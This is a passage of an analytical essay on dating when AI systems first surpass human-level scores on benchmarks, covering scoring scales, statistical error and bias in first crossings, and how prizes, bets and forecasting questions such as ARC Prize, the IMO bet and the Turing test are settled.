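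Barton concludes more broadly that benchmarks should move towards tasks that no single person could do and that many experts may need tens of hours to build. Mercor sells that kind of work, so it has an interest in the conclusion. The scores may still be right, but it would be useful for someone without that interest to repeat the study.

A big advantage of retrospective tests is that every model faces the same tasks under similar conditions, and an old model can't have memorised tasks written after its training. But they can give a date that is too late. On GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option science questions from the GPQA benchmark, Epoch AI measured an average of 15% for the older model Yi-34B-Chat, although guessing would get 25%. The model lost points because it didn't give its answers in the required format. Epoch AI also has no results of its own for models such as PaLM and Gopher,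 which it couldn't run because their developers used them only internally. If one of those was the first to pass a threshold, a later test of the available models would miss it.

A new harness can give an old model abilities that users couldn't get from it when it was released. When a developer publishes a new score for an old model, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.3-Codex on OSWorld, the model's release date is therefore safe to use only if the new settings were available then. Otherwise, the date of the new test is better.

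### The formula behind the charts

Many charts of AI progress put several benchmarks on one axis, which requires converting their scores to a common scale. In Contextual AI's *Plotting Progress in AI*, Douwe Kiela and three colleagues (2023) explain how they did this for a chart that they first published in 2021. Their formula is equivalent to

progress = (score − initial score) / (human score − initial score)

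with 1 subtracted from the result. The initial score is the best result in the paper that introduced the benchmark. With the formula as written here, progress is 0 at the initial score and 1, or 100%, at the human score. On Contextual AI's version of the scale, the same two points are at −1 and 0.

Take OSWorld, where the initial score was about 12%, the usual human score is 72.4%, and the best score in Stanford's 2026 AI Index is 66.3%. Progress is

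(66.3 − 12) / (72.4 − 12) = 54.3 / 60.4 ≈ 90%

If the chart started instead with a system that scored 40%, the result would be

(66.3 − 40) / (72.4 − 40) = 26.3 / 32.4 ≈ 81%

The slope also changes, from about 1.7 percentage points of progress per test point with the lower initial score to 3.1 with the higher one. But the crossing date stays the same, because the numerator and denominator are equal exactly when the system's score equals the human score, whatever the initial score is.

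This affects claims that AI now masters benchmarks faster than it used to. Every line on the chart rises the same height from its first point to the human level, whether the first system scored 5 points below people or 60. A steep line can therefore mean that AI improved quickly, or that the benchmark's creators started with a system that was already close to the human level. Contextual AI's finding that systems reached the human level on GLUE within a year doesn't depend on the chart's scale, because it is about time, but it does depend on how good AI already was when GLUE came out.

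Stanford HAI's AI Index uses a simpler scale, dividing the score by the human score. A score of 66.3% on OSWorld becomes about 92%. This scale also gives the same crossing date, but scores above 100% are hard to compare across benchmarks. A perfect score would be 138% of the human level on OSWorld but only about 105% on ImageNet's top-5 metric, because the human score there is much closer to 100%.

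### How the main charts and datasets differ

Five well-known sources date different things and treat later corrections differently.

| Source | What it dates | Where its human scores come from | What happens to later corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual AI | Results found mostly through Papers with Code | One score for each benchmark | A new chart replaced the 2021 one in 2023 |
| Our World in Data | The year of each result | Contextual AI's data | Yearly updates planned, but the data end in 2023 |
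| Stanford HAI | The best score of each year | An "established" baseline for each task | They have to wait for a new edition |
| Epoch AI | Individual models' scores, with release dates | Separate studies of some benchmarks | It updates the data and separates some versions |
| AI Impacts | The years in which AI reached beginner and top human levels | Published studies and its own small tests | It can revise a page, but old baselines may remain |

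Our World in Data's *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance* (2024) puts the human level at 0 and the initial score at −100. It also replaces benchmark names with names of abilities, so SQuAD 1.1 becomes "Reading comprehension" and SuperGLUE becomes "Nuanced language interpretation". These labels make the chart easier to read, but when the SQuAD 1.1 line crosses zero, AI seems to have reached the human level at reading in general rather than on a particular set of questions about Wikipedia articles.

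Our World in Data last updated these scores in April 2024 and expected the next update on 17 December 2026. Until then, the chart can't show any crossing of the human level after 2023. Contextual AI found many of the results through Papers with Code, which has since closed, so anyone extending the series will need another source.

The AI Index is more current. According to its appendix, Stanford HAI takes scores from leaderboards, public repositories and company publications, and assumes that the companies' figures are accurate, so a self-reported score can set the year's record without any outside check. The text can also confuse readers about units. It says performance on SWE-bench Verified rose from about 60% in 2024 to nearly 100% in 2025, while Epoch AI gives the best actual score for 2025 as 81%. The AI Index's figure is presumably a percentage of the human baseline, not of the tasks.

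Epoch AI runs some benchmarks itself and takes results for others from official leaderboards or other primary sources, with a link for each result. Its own results sometimes differ from those developers report. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI measured an average of 55% over 16 runs. This model would cross a 60% threshold on a chart of company figures but not on Epoch AI's.

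Epoch AI also warns readers when a test has changed. OSWorld's maintainers rewrote most of its task instructions in July 2025 and have changed another 10% since, so Epoch AI considers the value of comparisons over time uncertain. OSWorld 2.0 has 108 much longer tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. Epoch AI treats it as a separate benchmark and charts only the share of tasks a system completes in full, although the leaderboard also includes partial credit.

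AI Impacts asks how long AI takes to pass through the whole range of human skill. Its *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates about 49 years from beginner to superhuman chess, compared with more than 30 for Go. Dates to the nearest year are precise enough for such long periods. For ImageNet, AI Impacts cites a December 2015 paper for a level that an earlier system had reached that February, but the year is 2015 either way. Rounding to the year would suit recent benchmarks poorly, because AI can go from far below the human level to above it on them within a single year.

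### One human scale for many benchmarks

All five sources date crossings on one benchmark or game at a time. In early 2026, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to date when AI reached human expertise across many benchmarks at once. Its paper, *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone*, builds on a method by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind.

Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* starts from the problem that a test can only compare systems in its middle range, because all very weak systems score near 0% and all very strong ones near 100%. The method links easy and hard tests through the systems that took several of them. It gives each system a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and expects a score of roughly

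1 / (1 + e^(−k(C − D)))

where k describes how sharply the benchmark separates weak systems from strong ones. A system whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores together.

The Policy Lab added groups of people to the data as if they were AI models, using human scores from earlier studies.

| Human group | Estimated capability | When AI passed it |
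|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | Late 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | Early 2024 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | 2025 |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | No model in the data |
| Top performer | 4.53 | No model in the data; forecast for October 2027 |

The strongest model in the data was GPT-5, at 2.81. The forecast for top performers extends the past trend in a straight line and has a 95% interval from May 2027 to March 2028. These dates may well be too late, because GPT-6 Astra scored 98% in September 2026 on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, which the Policy Lab counts among the hardest benchmarks in its data.

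These dates apply only to technical and scientific tests, because the Policy Lab left out 8 of the 38 benchmarks, mainly tests of common sense. When it included them, the average human ranked above the domain experts. Researchers had mostly tested ordinary people on common-sense questions, which are easy for people but hard for AI, and the method gives high capability ratings for good scores on questions that are hard for AI. The sensible order of the human groups therefore depends on which benchmarks the Policy Lab kept. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a later version, still had too little data to find the order, so it built part of the order into the calculation, for example by requiring experts to be at least as good as generalists on every skill.

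Most groups have only two to four scores, and some of these are poor measurements. The committee of experts has two. One is the 35% that teams in Epoch AI's FrontierMath competition collectively solved, on a harder mix of problems than the full benchmark's. The other, for a finance test, measures how often experts agreed with each other rather than how well they scored. The domain experts have two different scores on GPQA Diamond, 69.7% and 81.2%, from different groups of people. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab itself calls the lack of data the biggest obstacle.

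A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that AI clearly hasn't overtaken average people or experts, because both still have jobs. Domenech, a researcher at the Policy Lab, replied that real experts had taken these tests under time limits and scored below the best models, but agreed that this doesn't mean models can replace them. This reply is fair about the tests. The problem is mostly that names such as "Domain Expert" make a result about short, well-defined questions sound like one about a profession.

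Another objection is that a single scale can't describe AI, which is often better than experts at one task and worse than ordinary people at another. *Tracking AI Progress Across 18 Cognitive Dimensions* avoids this by scoring models separately on 18 dimensions. It finds that language models overtook good students aged 13 to 14 in 2023–2024 on every dimension where it could compare them. With separate scales, each ability can have its own date, but each ability also needs its own human scores.

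## How chance affects the first score above a threshold

Luck can decide which system seems to pass the human level first. In September 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview model beat a group of experts on GPQA Diamond by 3.6 percentage points, or about seven of the 198 questions. The model might have scored below the experts on another run, or if the questions or the experts had been different.

### Errors from questions, runs and people

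A benchmark's questions are a sample of the many that its creators could have written, and another sample might have been easier or harder. If a system answers n independent questions once each and gets a share p of them right, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

For a score of 70% on GPQA Diamond, this gives

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 198) ≈ 0.033

or 3.3 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 64% to 76%.

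This standard error also includes the variation in a model's answers from run to run. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two parts. Let V be the variance between questions in the model's chance of success, σ² the average variance of its answers to the same question, and K the number of answers it gives to each question. Then

SE² = (V + σ²/K)/n

If the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across the questions, V is 1/12 and σ² is 1/6. Having the model answer each question four times instead of once then halves SE², but more repeats can't remove the part that comes from V. The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error.

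A model's benchmark score often varies by a point or two between runs. *The Tell-Tale Norm* (2026) reports a standard deviation of less than 2 points on GPQA over eight runs. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), a test of how well models use particle physics software, ran ten models five times each on 28 tasks and found an average standard deviation of 1.3 points. Some models vary much more. In *When Elo Lies* (2026), MiniMax-M2 had a programming-contest rating of 1832 in one run and 1483 in another on the same problems, while Kimi K2's ratings stayed within 30 points. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) found that even when a model always chose its most probable next word, 1.2–2.3% of outcomes changed between two runs with identical settings.

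The people who set the human baseline are also a sample. If ten experts take a test, and experts' abilities have a standard deviation of 10 points, the average of their scores has a standard error of 10/√10, or about 3.2 points. This is as large as the error from the questions. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the number of experts it tested on GPQA Diamond, so nobody outside the company can calculate the standard error of their average.

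Differences between published baselines can be larger still. R&D World reports that Stanford's 2026 AI Index uses an expert score of 81.2% for GPQA, compared with 69.7% for OpenAI's experts. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* gives 65%, but according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), that score is for the full set of 448 GPQA questions. *Improvement in reasoning performance of LLMs over time* (baoilleach, 2026) lists Epoch AI's results for OpenAI's models, in which o1 is the first to pass 69.7%, in December 2024, and GPT-5 is the first to pass 81.2%, in August 2025.

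Whether the choice of questions counts as a source of error depends on the claim. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out that someone who cares only about one fixed set of questions can ignore this source of error. The claim "o1 beat the experts on these 198 questions" therefore needs much less evidence than "o1 is better than the experts at questions like these".

### OpenAI's experts and its first reasoning models

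GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA when the benchmark came out in November 2023. Ten months later, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) announced that o1 was the first model to surpass experts with PhDs on GPQA Diamond. Human Progress quotes a news report from the time that puts the experts' score at just under 70%. The usual figure, 69.7%, is 138 correct answers out of 198.

| Model | Score with one answer per question | Score with a majority vote of 64 answers |
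|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.6% | 56.1% |
| o1-preview | 73.3% | 78.3% |
| o1 | 77.3% | 78.0% |

No whole number of correct answers out of 198 gives 73.3%, so OpenAI probably averaged several runs for that score. Averaging would have reduced the luck in o1-preview's answers, but not the luck in which questions were on the test. For example, o1 scored 92.8% in physics but only 64.7% in chemistry, so a test with more chemistry and less physics would have lowered its score.

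If one treats the people and the model as if they had taken separate tests, the standard error of the difference between them is

√(SE_A² + SE_B²)

The standard error of the lead is about 4.5 points for o1-preview and 4.4 for o1, so their leads of 3.6 and 7.6 points are about 0.8 and 1.7 standard errors. Both are below the usual cutoff of 1.96 for statistical significance, so by this calculation even o1's lead could be due to chance.

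### Comparing people and models question by question

That calculation wastes information, because the people and the models answered the same questions. If a question is unusually hard for both, it lowers both scores and hardly affects the difference. A paired comparison takes advantage of this. Let dᵢ be the model's score on question i minus the people's score on it, and d̄ the average of these differences. The standard error of d̄ is

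√( Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² / (n(n − 1)) )

Only questions that one side got right and the other got wrong are evidence that either side is better. Suppose o1 got 153 questions right and the experts 138, a lead of 15 questions, or 7.6 percentage points. If o1 alone was right on 20 questions and the experts alone on 5, the standard error is about 2.5 points, and the lead is very unlikely to be luck. If those numbers were 45 and 30, roughly as expected if the two sides' mistakes were unrelated, the standard error would be about 4.3 points and the lead would not be significant. A lead of 15 questions is significant if the two sides differed on fewer than about 60. OpenAI's announcement doesn't include the experts' results on each question, so outsiders can't check how many they differed on.

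Wang found that when two models take the same test, the paired standard error is usually close to the standard error of a single model's score. If this also held for people and models, the paired standard error would be about 3 points here, so o1's lead would be significant and o1-preview's would not. But the rule may not apply to comparisons between people and models, because models resemble each other in ways that people and models don't.

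Combining paired comparison with repeated runs can help a lot. Wang calculates that on HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, two models have to differ by 11 points for a significant result if one treats their results as separate and uses one answer per problem. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and pairing with averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4. Miller gives a similar example with 198 questions, in which using ten answers per question reduces the smallest gap that a test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. (One of the variances should be 1/12 rather than 1/9, which makes the figures about 12.9 and 6.8.) When researchers compare an AI system with people, they can average away only the system's share of the variation, because people remember the questions.

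### Why the first crossing tends to look too early

The date of the first crossing tends to be too early, even if every score is as likely to be too high as too low, because one lucky score is enough to set it. Suppose ten systems are each truly one point below the human score, and their scores vary with a standard deviation of one point. Each system has a 16% chance of scoring above the human level, but the chance that at least one does is about 82%.

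For ten equally able systems with independent, normally distributed errors, the best score is on average 1.54 standard deviations above their true score. If the standard deviation is 1 point and systems improve by 2 points a month, the crossing date is too early by about

1.54 / 2 = 0.77 months

or a little over three weeks. This assumes that the systems are tested at about the same time, with one run each, and that the human score is exactly right. In practice one system is often clearly the best, which leaves less room for luck.

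It would be a mistake to use the full standard error of 3.3 points in this calculation, which would make the date two and a half months too early. The errors are not independent, because all ten systems answer the same questions. If the questions happen to suit AI, all ten scores will be too high, and choosing the best one doesn't add to that part of the error. When each pair of errors has a correlation of r, the best of ten scores is too high by an average of

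1.54 × SE × √(1 − r)

With a standard error of 3.3 points and a correlation of 0.9, this comes to about 1.6 points. The error that all systems share can still move the crossing date a lot, but it is as likely to make it too late as too early.

Developers can increase the bias by publishing the best of several results, as OpenAI did with Astra's levels of reasoning effort. If six levels were equally good and each score had a standard deviation of 1 point, publishing the highest score would add about 1.3 points on average.

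There is weak evidence of a small bias like this on GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI compared published scores for eight models with its own results, found no significant differences, and concluded that developers rarely overstate their scores. But six of the seven scores reported by developers were higher than Epoch AI's, and the average difference across all seven was 1.1 points. Without bias, six or more would be higher about 6% of the time. Epoch AI's test would also easily miss a small bias, because its standard errors include variation from the choice of questions, even though both sets of scores used the same questions.

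### Four rules for a crossing

The simplest rule counts any score above the human level. It needs no extra data, but it is the most vulnerable to luck.

A stricter rule requires the lower end of the score's 95% confidence interval to be above the human level. On GPQA Diamond, a system would have to score about 76% to pass a human score of 69.7%. If systems improve by 2 points a month, this would typically make the date about three months too late, much more than the three-week error it is meant to prevent. Allowing for error in the human score as well would raise the requirement to about 78% without pairing the two scores by question, and o1 would just miss it. For a claim about these 198 questions only, a margin of 2 points would be enough if scores vary by 1 point from run to run.

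Another option is to wait until someone repeats the result. This guards against a lucky run or a developer's choice of settings, but it doesn't help if the questions happened to favour AI or the human score was too low. It is also often impossible. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) examined 49,865 combinations of a model and a benchmark, and found that 98.2% had results from only one party.

The last rule counts a crossing only if later systems also score above the human level. This gives good evidence that AI has reached that level, but weaker evidence about when, since later systems are usually better and might pass even if the original result was a fluke. The rule should consider only later systems meant to be among the strongest. For example, GPT-4.1's score of 67% in April 2025 doesn't show that AI had fallen back below the experts, because GPT-4.1 doesn't use OpenAI's reasoning method.

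The table applies the rules to OpenAI's models, with the human score fixed at 69.7%.

| Rule | Result that satisfies it | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Any score above the human level | o1-preview, 73.3% | 12 September 2024 |
| Lower 95% limit above the human level | o1, 77.3% | 12 September 2024 |
| Another party repeats the result | o1, 76% on average in Epoch AI's 16 runs | December 2024 at the earliest |
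| A later system also passes | o3-mini, 77% | January 2025 |

The rules give dates within about four months of each other because o1-preview scored 23 points higher than GPT-4o, a jump that spanned most of the range in which the rules disagree. The choice of rule matters more when the margin is tiny, as on OSWorld or on SQuAD 2.0, where a system passed the human F1 score by 0.02 points.

For most purposes, it seems best to use the date of the first score above the human level and to report the margin and its standard error. If the margin is small, the date can be given as an interval from that score to the first one that is clearly above the human level. Requiring a clear margin from the start makes more sense when a false alarm would have serious consequences, for instance if a crossing triggers a legal duty.

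None of these rules works well near the top of the scale. Artificial Analysis lists GPT-6 Astra at 96.3% and 96.1% at two levels of effort, followed by Gemini 3.8 Flash at 95.3%. One question is worth about 0.5 points, so the highest and lowest of these scores differ by two questions, and each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points. With a threshold of 95%, chance could easily decide which model passed first. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) no longer includes new models because the benchmark is saturated.

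### How often developers publish error bars

Miller, who works at Anthropic, recommends that developers publish the number of questions and the standard error with each score, and paired differences when they compare models. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) includes a conference checklist on which researchers are asked to explain which kinds of variation their error bars cover and how they calculated them. The kind of variation matters because error bars based only on repeated runs leave out variation from the choice of questions. Intervals also vary in size, and Epoch AI's main charts show one standard error either side of a score, which is about a 68% interval rather than the more common 95%.

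Many developers don't follow this advice. In 2024, Miller described error bars as "noticeably absent" from question-and-answer tests, with Meta's report on Llama 3 as an exception. OpenAI's table of o1 results from September 2024 has none. *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for calculating error bars, finds that researchers still mostly publish scores without them.

Figures for how many developers include error bars are hard to find, but *Evaluation Cards* found that 96.5% of reported results lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce them. Where a developer and an outside evaluator had both reported a result, the outside evaluators supplied 16.6% of these details on average, and the developers supplied none.

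Published error bars can also be too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical methods give standard errors 40–60% below their true size. If the reported standard error were 2 points, the true one would then be between 3.3 and 5 points, and a model that seemed clearly above the human level might not be.

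## How prizes, bets and forecasting questions settle the matter

Someone who runs a prize, a bet or a forecasting question eventually has to give a yes or no answer on whether AI has reached the human level, while a researcher who isn't sure when it did can publish a range of dates. The answer usually comes from comparing a new result with a rule written years earlier, and the conditions in that rule can matter as much as the score.

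### ARC Prize's conditions for its grand prize

ARC Prize's contests use the same kinds of puzzles as its leaderboards, but with much stricter rules. In 2026, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* offers a grand prize of $275,000 for scoring 85% on the private puzzles within the computing limits of Kaggle, which hosts the contest. Under the 2025 rules in *ARC Prize 2025*, an entry could use about $50 of computation, or roughly $0.42 for each of 120 puzzles. Entrants had to publish their code before they received their official scores. Entries also have to run offline.

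A total of 1,455 teams made 15,154 submissions in 2025. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that the winning team, NVARC, scored 24.03% at a cost of about $0.20 per puzzle, and that the runner-up scored 16.53%.

Commercial models have since done far better. Claude Fable 5 scored 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2 by June 2026, and GPT-6.2 scored 95.8% in November. Neither score could win the prize, because ARC Prize measured both on the semi-private puzzles, the models run on remote computers that entries can't reach while offline, and the developers haven't published the models. For the same reasons, o3-preview's 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 couldn't win a prize in 2024.

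The ARC-AGI-3 contest shows a similar pattern, with a smaller gap. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* offers $700,000 to the first eligible system that scores 100%, and carries the prize over to the next year if nobody wins. GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% by 4 December 2026, but the best competition entry scored 72.56%.

The LessWrong post *Francois Chollet inadvertently limits his claim on ARC-AGI* objects that such rules measure how good open-source AI is, not whether any AI can be general. One reply defends the ban on internet access as the only way to keep the test puzzles secret. That doesn't justify the openness rule, which exists so that other researchers can build on the winning methods. ARC Prize therefore pays only for methods they can read. This is a sensible use of prize money, but it means an unclaimed prize is evidence about cheap, open systems and not about the best AI.

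Forecasters can easily miss this distinction. On Manifold, a prediction market site, *Will the ARC-AGI Grand Prize be claimed* pays out on "yes" only if ARC Prize awards at least part of the grand prize before 2027. The market's price could be low even if every leading model scored above 85%.

### AI results at the International Mathematical Olympiad

Contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for people under 20, have nine hours over two days to solve six problems. In 2024, a Google system solved four of the problems, enough for a silver medal. But it took two to three days, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest*, so it did not match a silver medallist under contest conditions.

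In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-level results at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) gives both scores as 35 out of 42. Five human contestants got full marks that year. OpenAI's proofs may well have been as good as Google DeepMind's, but OpenAI had its own panel grade them, while the IMO's organisers graded Google DeepMind's.

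AI reached full marks in July 2026, when the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu (also called RedNote) announced perfect scores. Only seven of the 666 human contestants did as well. According to Xiaohongshu, as quoted in The Standard, companies received the problems after the human exam and had a time limit, nobody could help the AI, and the organisers graded Xiaohongshu's solutions.

An investor, Deedy Das, also gave the problems to four other leading AI models and reported that each scored 42 out of 42. The two companies' results are therefore unlikely to be flukes, but Das ran the test himself, so it isn't an official result. A prize for "the first perfect score at the IMO" would have to specify whether such private tests count, and whether to use the date of the exam, the grading or the announcement.

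### The bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky

Two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, had published predictions in February 2022 about the IMO. According to *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gave less than an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest could win gold in at least one year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave more than a 16% chance.

They bet reputation rather than money. If AI won gold, Yudkowsky would earn one bit of "epistemic credit", because he had given the event twice the probability that Christiano had:

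log₂(16/8) = 1 bit

If AI didn't win gold, the same formula would give Christiano only log₂(92/84), or about 0.13 bits, since both men had expected that outcome.

The July 2025 results met the basic condition, but the details of the wording mattered in several ways.

The bet took its conditions from the IMO Grand Challenge, a proposed AI contest that required developers to publish their systems before the first day of the IMO. Yudkowsky objected that this requirement could make a prediction false even if the technical ability existed. Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind had published its model, so under this requirement there would have been no gold in 2025. The summary of the bet mentions "time controls etc." from the Grand Challenge, and it isn't clear whether "etc." includes the publication requirement.

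The IMO's problems and solutions go online after the contest, so later models may have trained on them. In a Manifold market on the bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, one trader expected that by December 2025 models would certainly be able to get gold on that year's problems, simply because they had seen them. Requiring that the AI be built before the contest avoids this problem.

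Yudkowsky had also predicted, more loosely, that the ability would exist by the end of 2025, which researchers could test on old problems that the AI hadn't seen. Christiano preferred the stricter wording for settling the bet because it was more precise and didn't require anyone to judge whether a system had been fitted to the test. The choice made no difference in the end, because OpenAI announced its result on 19 July 2025, within days of the contest, so its model had almost certainly existed beforehand.

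Christiano also gave a 4% chance that AI would solve the single hardest problem in one of those years. He would have liked to choose that problem after seeing the exam, but thought it better to commit to a procedure. Under his full prediction, the hardest problem would be number 6, unless number 6 was geometry, or number 3 was combinatorics and number 6 was algebra. In either of those cases, it would be number 3.

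This procedure affected the result in 2024. Problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, so problem 3 counted as the hardest. Google's system solved problem 6 but not problem 3. Without the procedure, people could have argued about whether AI had solved the hardest problem, although the system's extra time would have been another reason to reject the result. In 2025 the procedure picked problem 6, and *hurtling through 2026* notes that all the gold-level models failed it. AI therefore met the gold condition but not the hardest-problem condition, although a commenter on the original bet had thought AI was more likely to solve the hardest problem than to win gold.

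The bet named neither a grader nor an adjudicator. A trader on the Manifold market asked what would happen if nobody knew how long a system had computed or how many attempts it had made, and neither bettor commented. Google DeepMind's officially graded result made that less of a problem. Another bet, described in *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, avoided two of the difficulties by explicitly dropping the openness condition and naming the writer Zvi Mowshowitz to rule on any disagreement.

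### Two versions of the Turing test

In the Turing test, a person exchanges text messages with a human and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Alan Turing proposed it in 1950 but left many details open, so people can disagree about whether a machine has passed even when they agree on the results.

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports an experiment whose first results came out in 2025. The participants were 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research volunteers. An interrogator chatted with a person and an AI side by side for up to five minutes, then decided which was the person. Some of the models were prompted to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The others were given only some background information and the fact that they were in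 a Turing test.

| AI system | Chosen as the human, undergraduates | Chosen as the human, Prolific |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69.2% | 75.5% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45.4% | 64.7% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 27.7% | 42.1% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26.4% | 47.1% |
| ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s | 18.3% | 27.4% |

Jones and Bergen count a system as passing if interrogators are not significantly better than chance at picking out the human. This makes a smaller experiment easier to pass. On Prolific, interrogators judged GPT-4.5 without the persona to be the human in 32 of 76 games. That isn't significantly below 50%, so by this criterion alone it passed in that group. If they had chosen it at the same rate in 300 games, it would have failed.

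Careless interrogators would also help a machine to pass, because random guessing gives a score of 50%. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to check for this, and interrogators identified it as a machine much more often than chance. They also applied a stricter criterion, that interrogators choose the AI as the human significantly more than half the time. GPT-4.5 with the persona met it in both groups, so its result doesn't depend on the weaker criterion. In a later version with 15-minute conversations, interrogators chose GPT-5 in 59.3% of games and Llama in 55.6%.

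These results are strong evidence that AI can imitate people in short chats, but they can't settle the best-known bet on the subject. In 2002, the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. The Long Now Foundation administers the bet, and *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) puts the stake at $20,000.

Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, sets out the rules. A committee with one member from each side and a third in between chooses three judges and three people to compete with the computer. Each judge interviews all four candidates for two hours each, which makes 24 hours of interviews per trial. The computer has to pass two tests:

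- At least two of the three judges must decide that it is human.
- The judges also rank the four candidates from least to most human. The computer's median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two of the three people.

The second condition is so strict that even a perfect imitator could fail a trial. If the judges couldn't tell the four candidates apart, they would rank them at random, and the computer would quite often rank below two of the people by chance.

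The rules also don't specify how many of a session's three or more trials the computer has to pass. If it had an even chance of passing each of three independent trials, it would have an 87.5% chance of passing at least one, but only a 12.5% chance of passing all three. The committee can set the number when it writes the detailed procedure, and it would be much better to do so before anyone knows the results.

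*How hard should the Turing test be?* reports that Kurzweil rejected a 2014 claim that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed a Turing test, although the result would have favoured him. He expected a long period of dubious claims. Forecasters on the site Metaculus have put the chance that AI passes the test in this bet at 85%, in answer to Barnett's (2020) question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*.

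### Metaculus' question on weakly general AI

Another Metaculus question combines a Turing test with three other tests. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked for the date when a single AI system would first be able to do all of the following:

- pass a Turing test of the kind required for the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a yearly chatbot contest
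- solve Winograd schemas, sentences in which working out what a pronoun refers to takes common sense
- score at the 75th percentile on the maths section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, from images of an exam paper of about 2015–2020
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 of its rooms with less than 100 hours of play

Several of these tests are now outdated. The Loebner Prize ended before anyone won its silver medal. Metaculus had a separate question about that medal, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), and closed it as "Ambiguous" in March 2025. The question on weakly general AI could continue because it accepts an equivalent test, but people then have to agree on what counts as equivalent. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that the Loebner criterion is the hardest of that question's four, since it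 is the only one with an opponent trying to make the AI fail. A five-minute chat with an untrained interrogator might not be hard enough.

The SAT has also changed to a digital format, and old papers are easy to find online, so a current model has probably been trained on many of them. The 1984 Atari game still exists, but a company gains little by testing its best model on it.

The requirement for a single system causes a different problem. gentic.news' *The Threshold of Weak AGI* reports researcher Ethan Mollick's claim that AI has met three of the four criteria, but with a different model for each. A newer model could very likely do everything the older ones could, but the rule requires someone to show this for one system.

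In late October 2025, the question was still open, and the forecasters' median date was 17 October 2027. At earlier points the median had been 18 October 2025 and 11 December 2026. The forecast moved later even though AI improved quickly over this period. One likely reason is that forecasters were partly predicting when somebody would run the four tests, not just when an AI could pass them.

A harder companion question, *When will the first general AI system*, can resolve through a demonstration, a credible statement by the developers, or a majority vote of a committee of the question's author and two AI experts. The official date is the day someone first publicly described the system and its abilities, even if the committee votes much later.

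### What makes a rule decidable

A few more sentences in the rule could have prevented most of these disputes. Suppose two people want to bet on whether AI will reach 85% on ARC-AGI-2, and they care about the best AI of any kind. They could write the following rule at the start of 2026.

| Part of the rule | Possible wording | Dispute it avoids |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The score on ARC Prize's Verified Leaderboard | Whether a company's own announcement counts |
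| Test version | The semi-private puzzles in use on 1 January 2026 | Whether a repaired or successor test counts |
| Permitted system | Any system ARC Prize lists, open or closed | Whether a commercial model counts |
| Deadline | ARC Prize lists the score by 31 December 2026 | Whether a December test published in January counts |
| Corrections | Changes count for 30 days after the listing, and later ones don't | Whether to reopen the bet after a withdrawal |
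| Adjudicator | A named person with no stake decides anything unclear | What to do if the leaderboard closes |

Claude Fable 5's score of 89.2% would have settled this bet as "yes" in the summer of 2026, but it would not have counted if the bet had required the same percentage under the grand prize's rules.

A longer waiting period before a bet is settled gives people more time to find mistakes and delays the result. ImageNet's organisers challenged Baidu's record score within weeks, so a 30-day wait would probably have been enough. But researchers took five years to measure people again on ImageNet with better labels, which is longer than bettors want to wait. A bet can stay settled even if historians later choose a different date.

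A rule can also cover the case where a test goes out of date. The Manifold market on the ARC grand prize accepts a successor test that ARC Prize officially designates. This keeps the market answerable, but the successor may be much harder, so forecasters have to predict what the organisers will do as well as how good AI will be.

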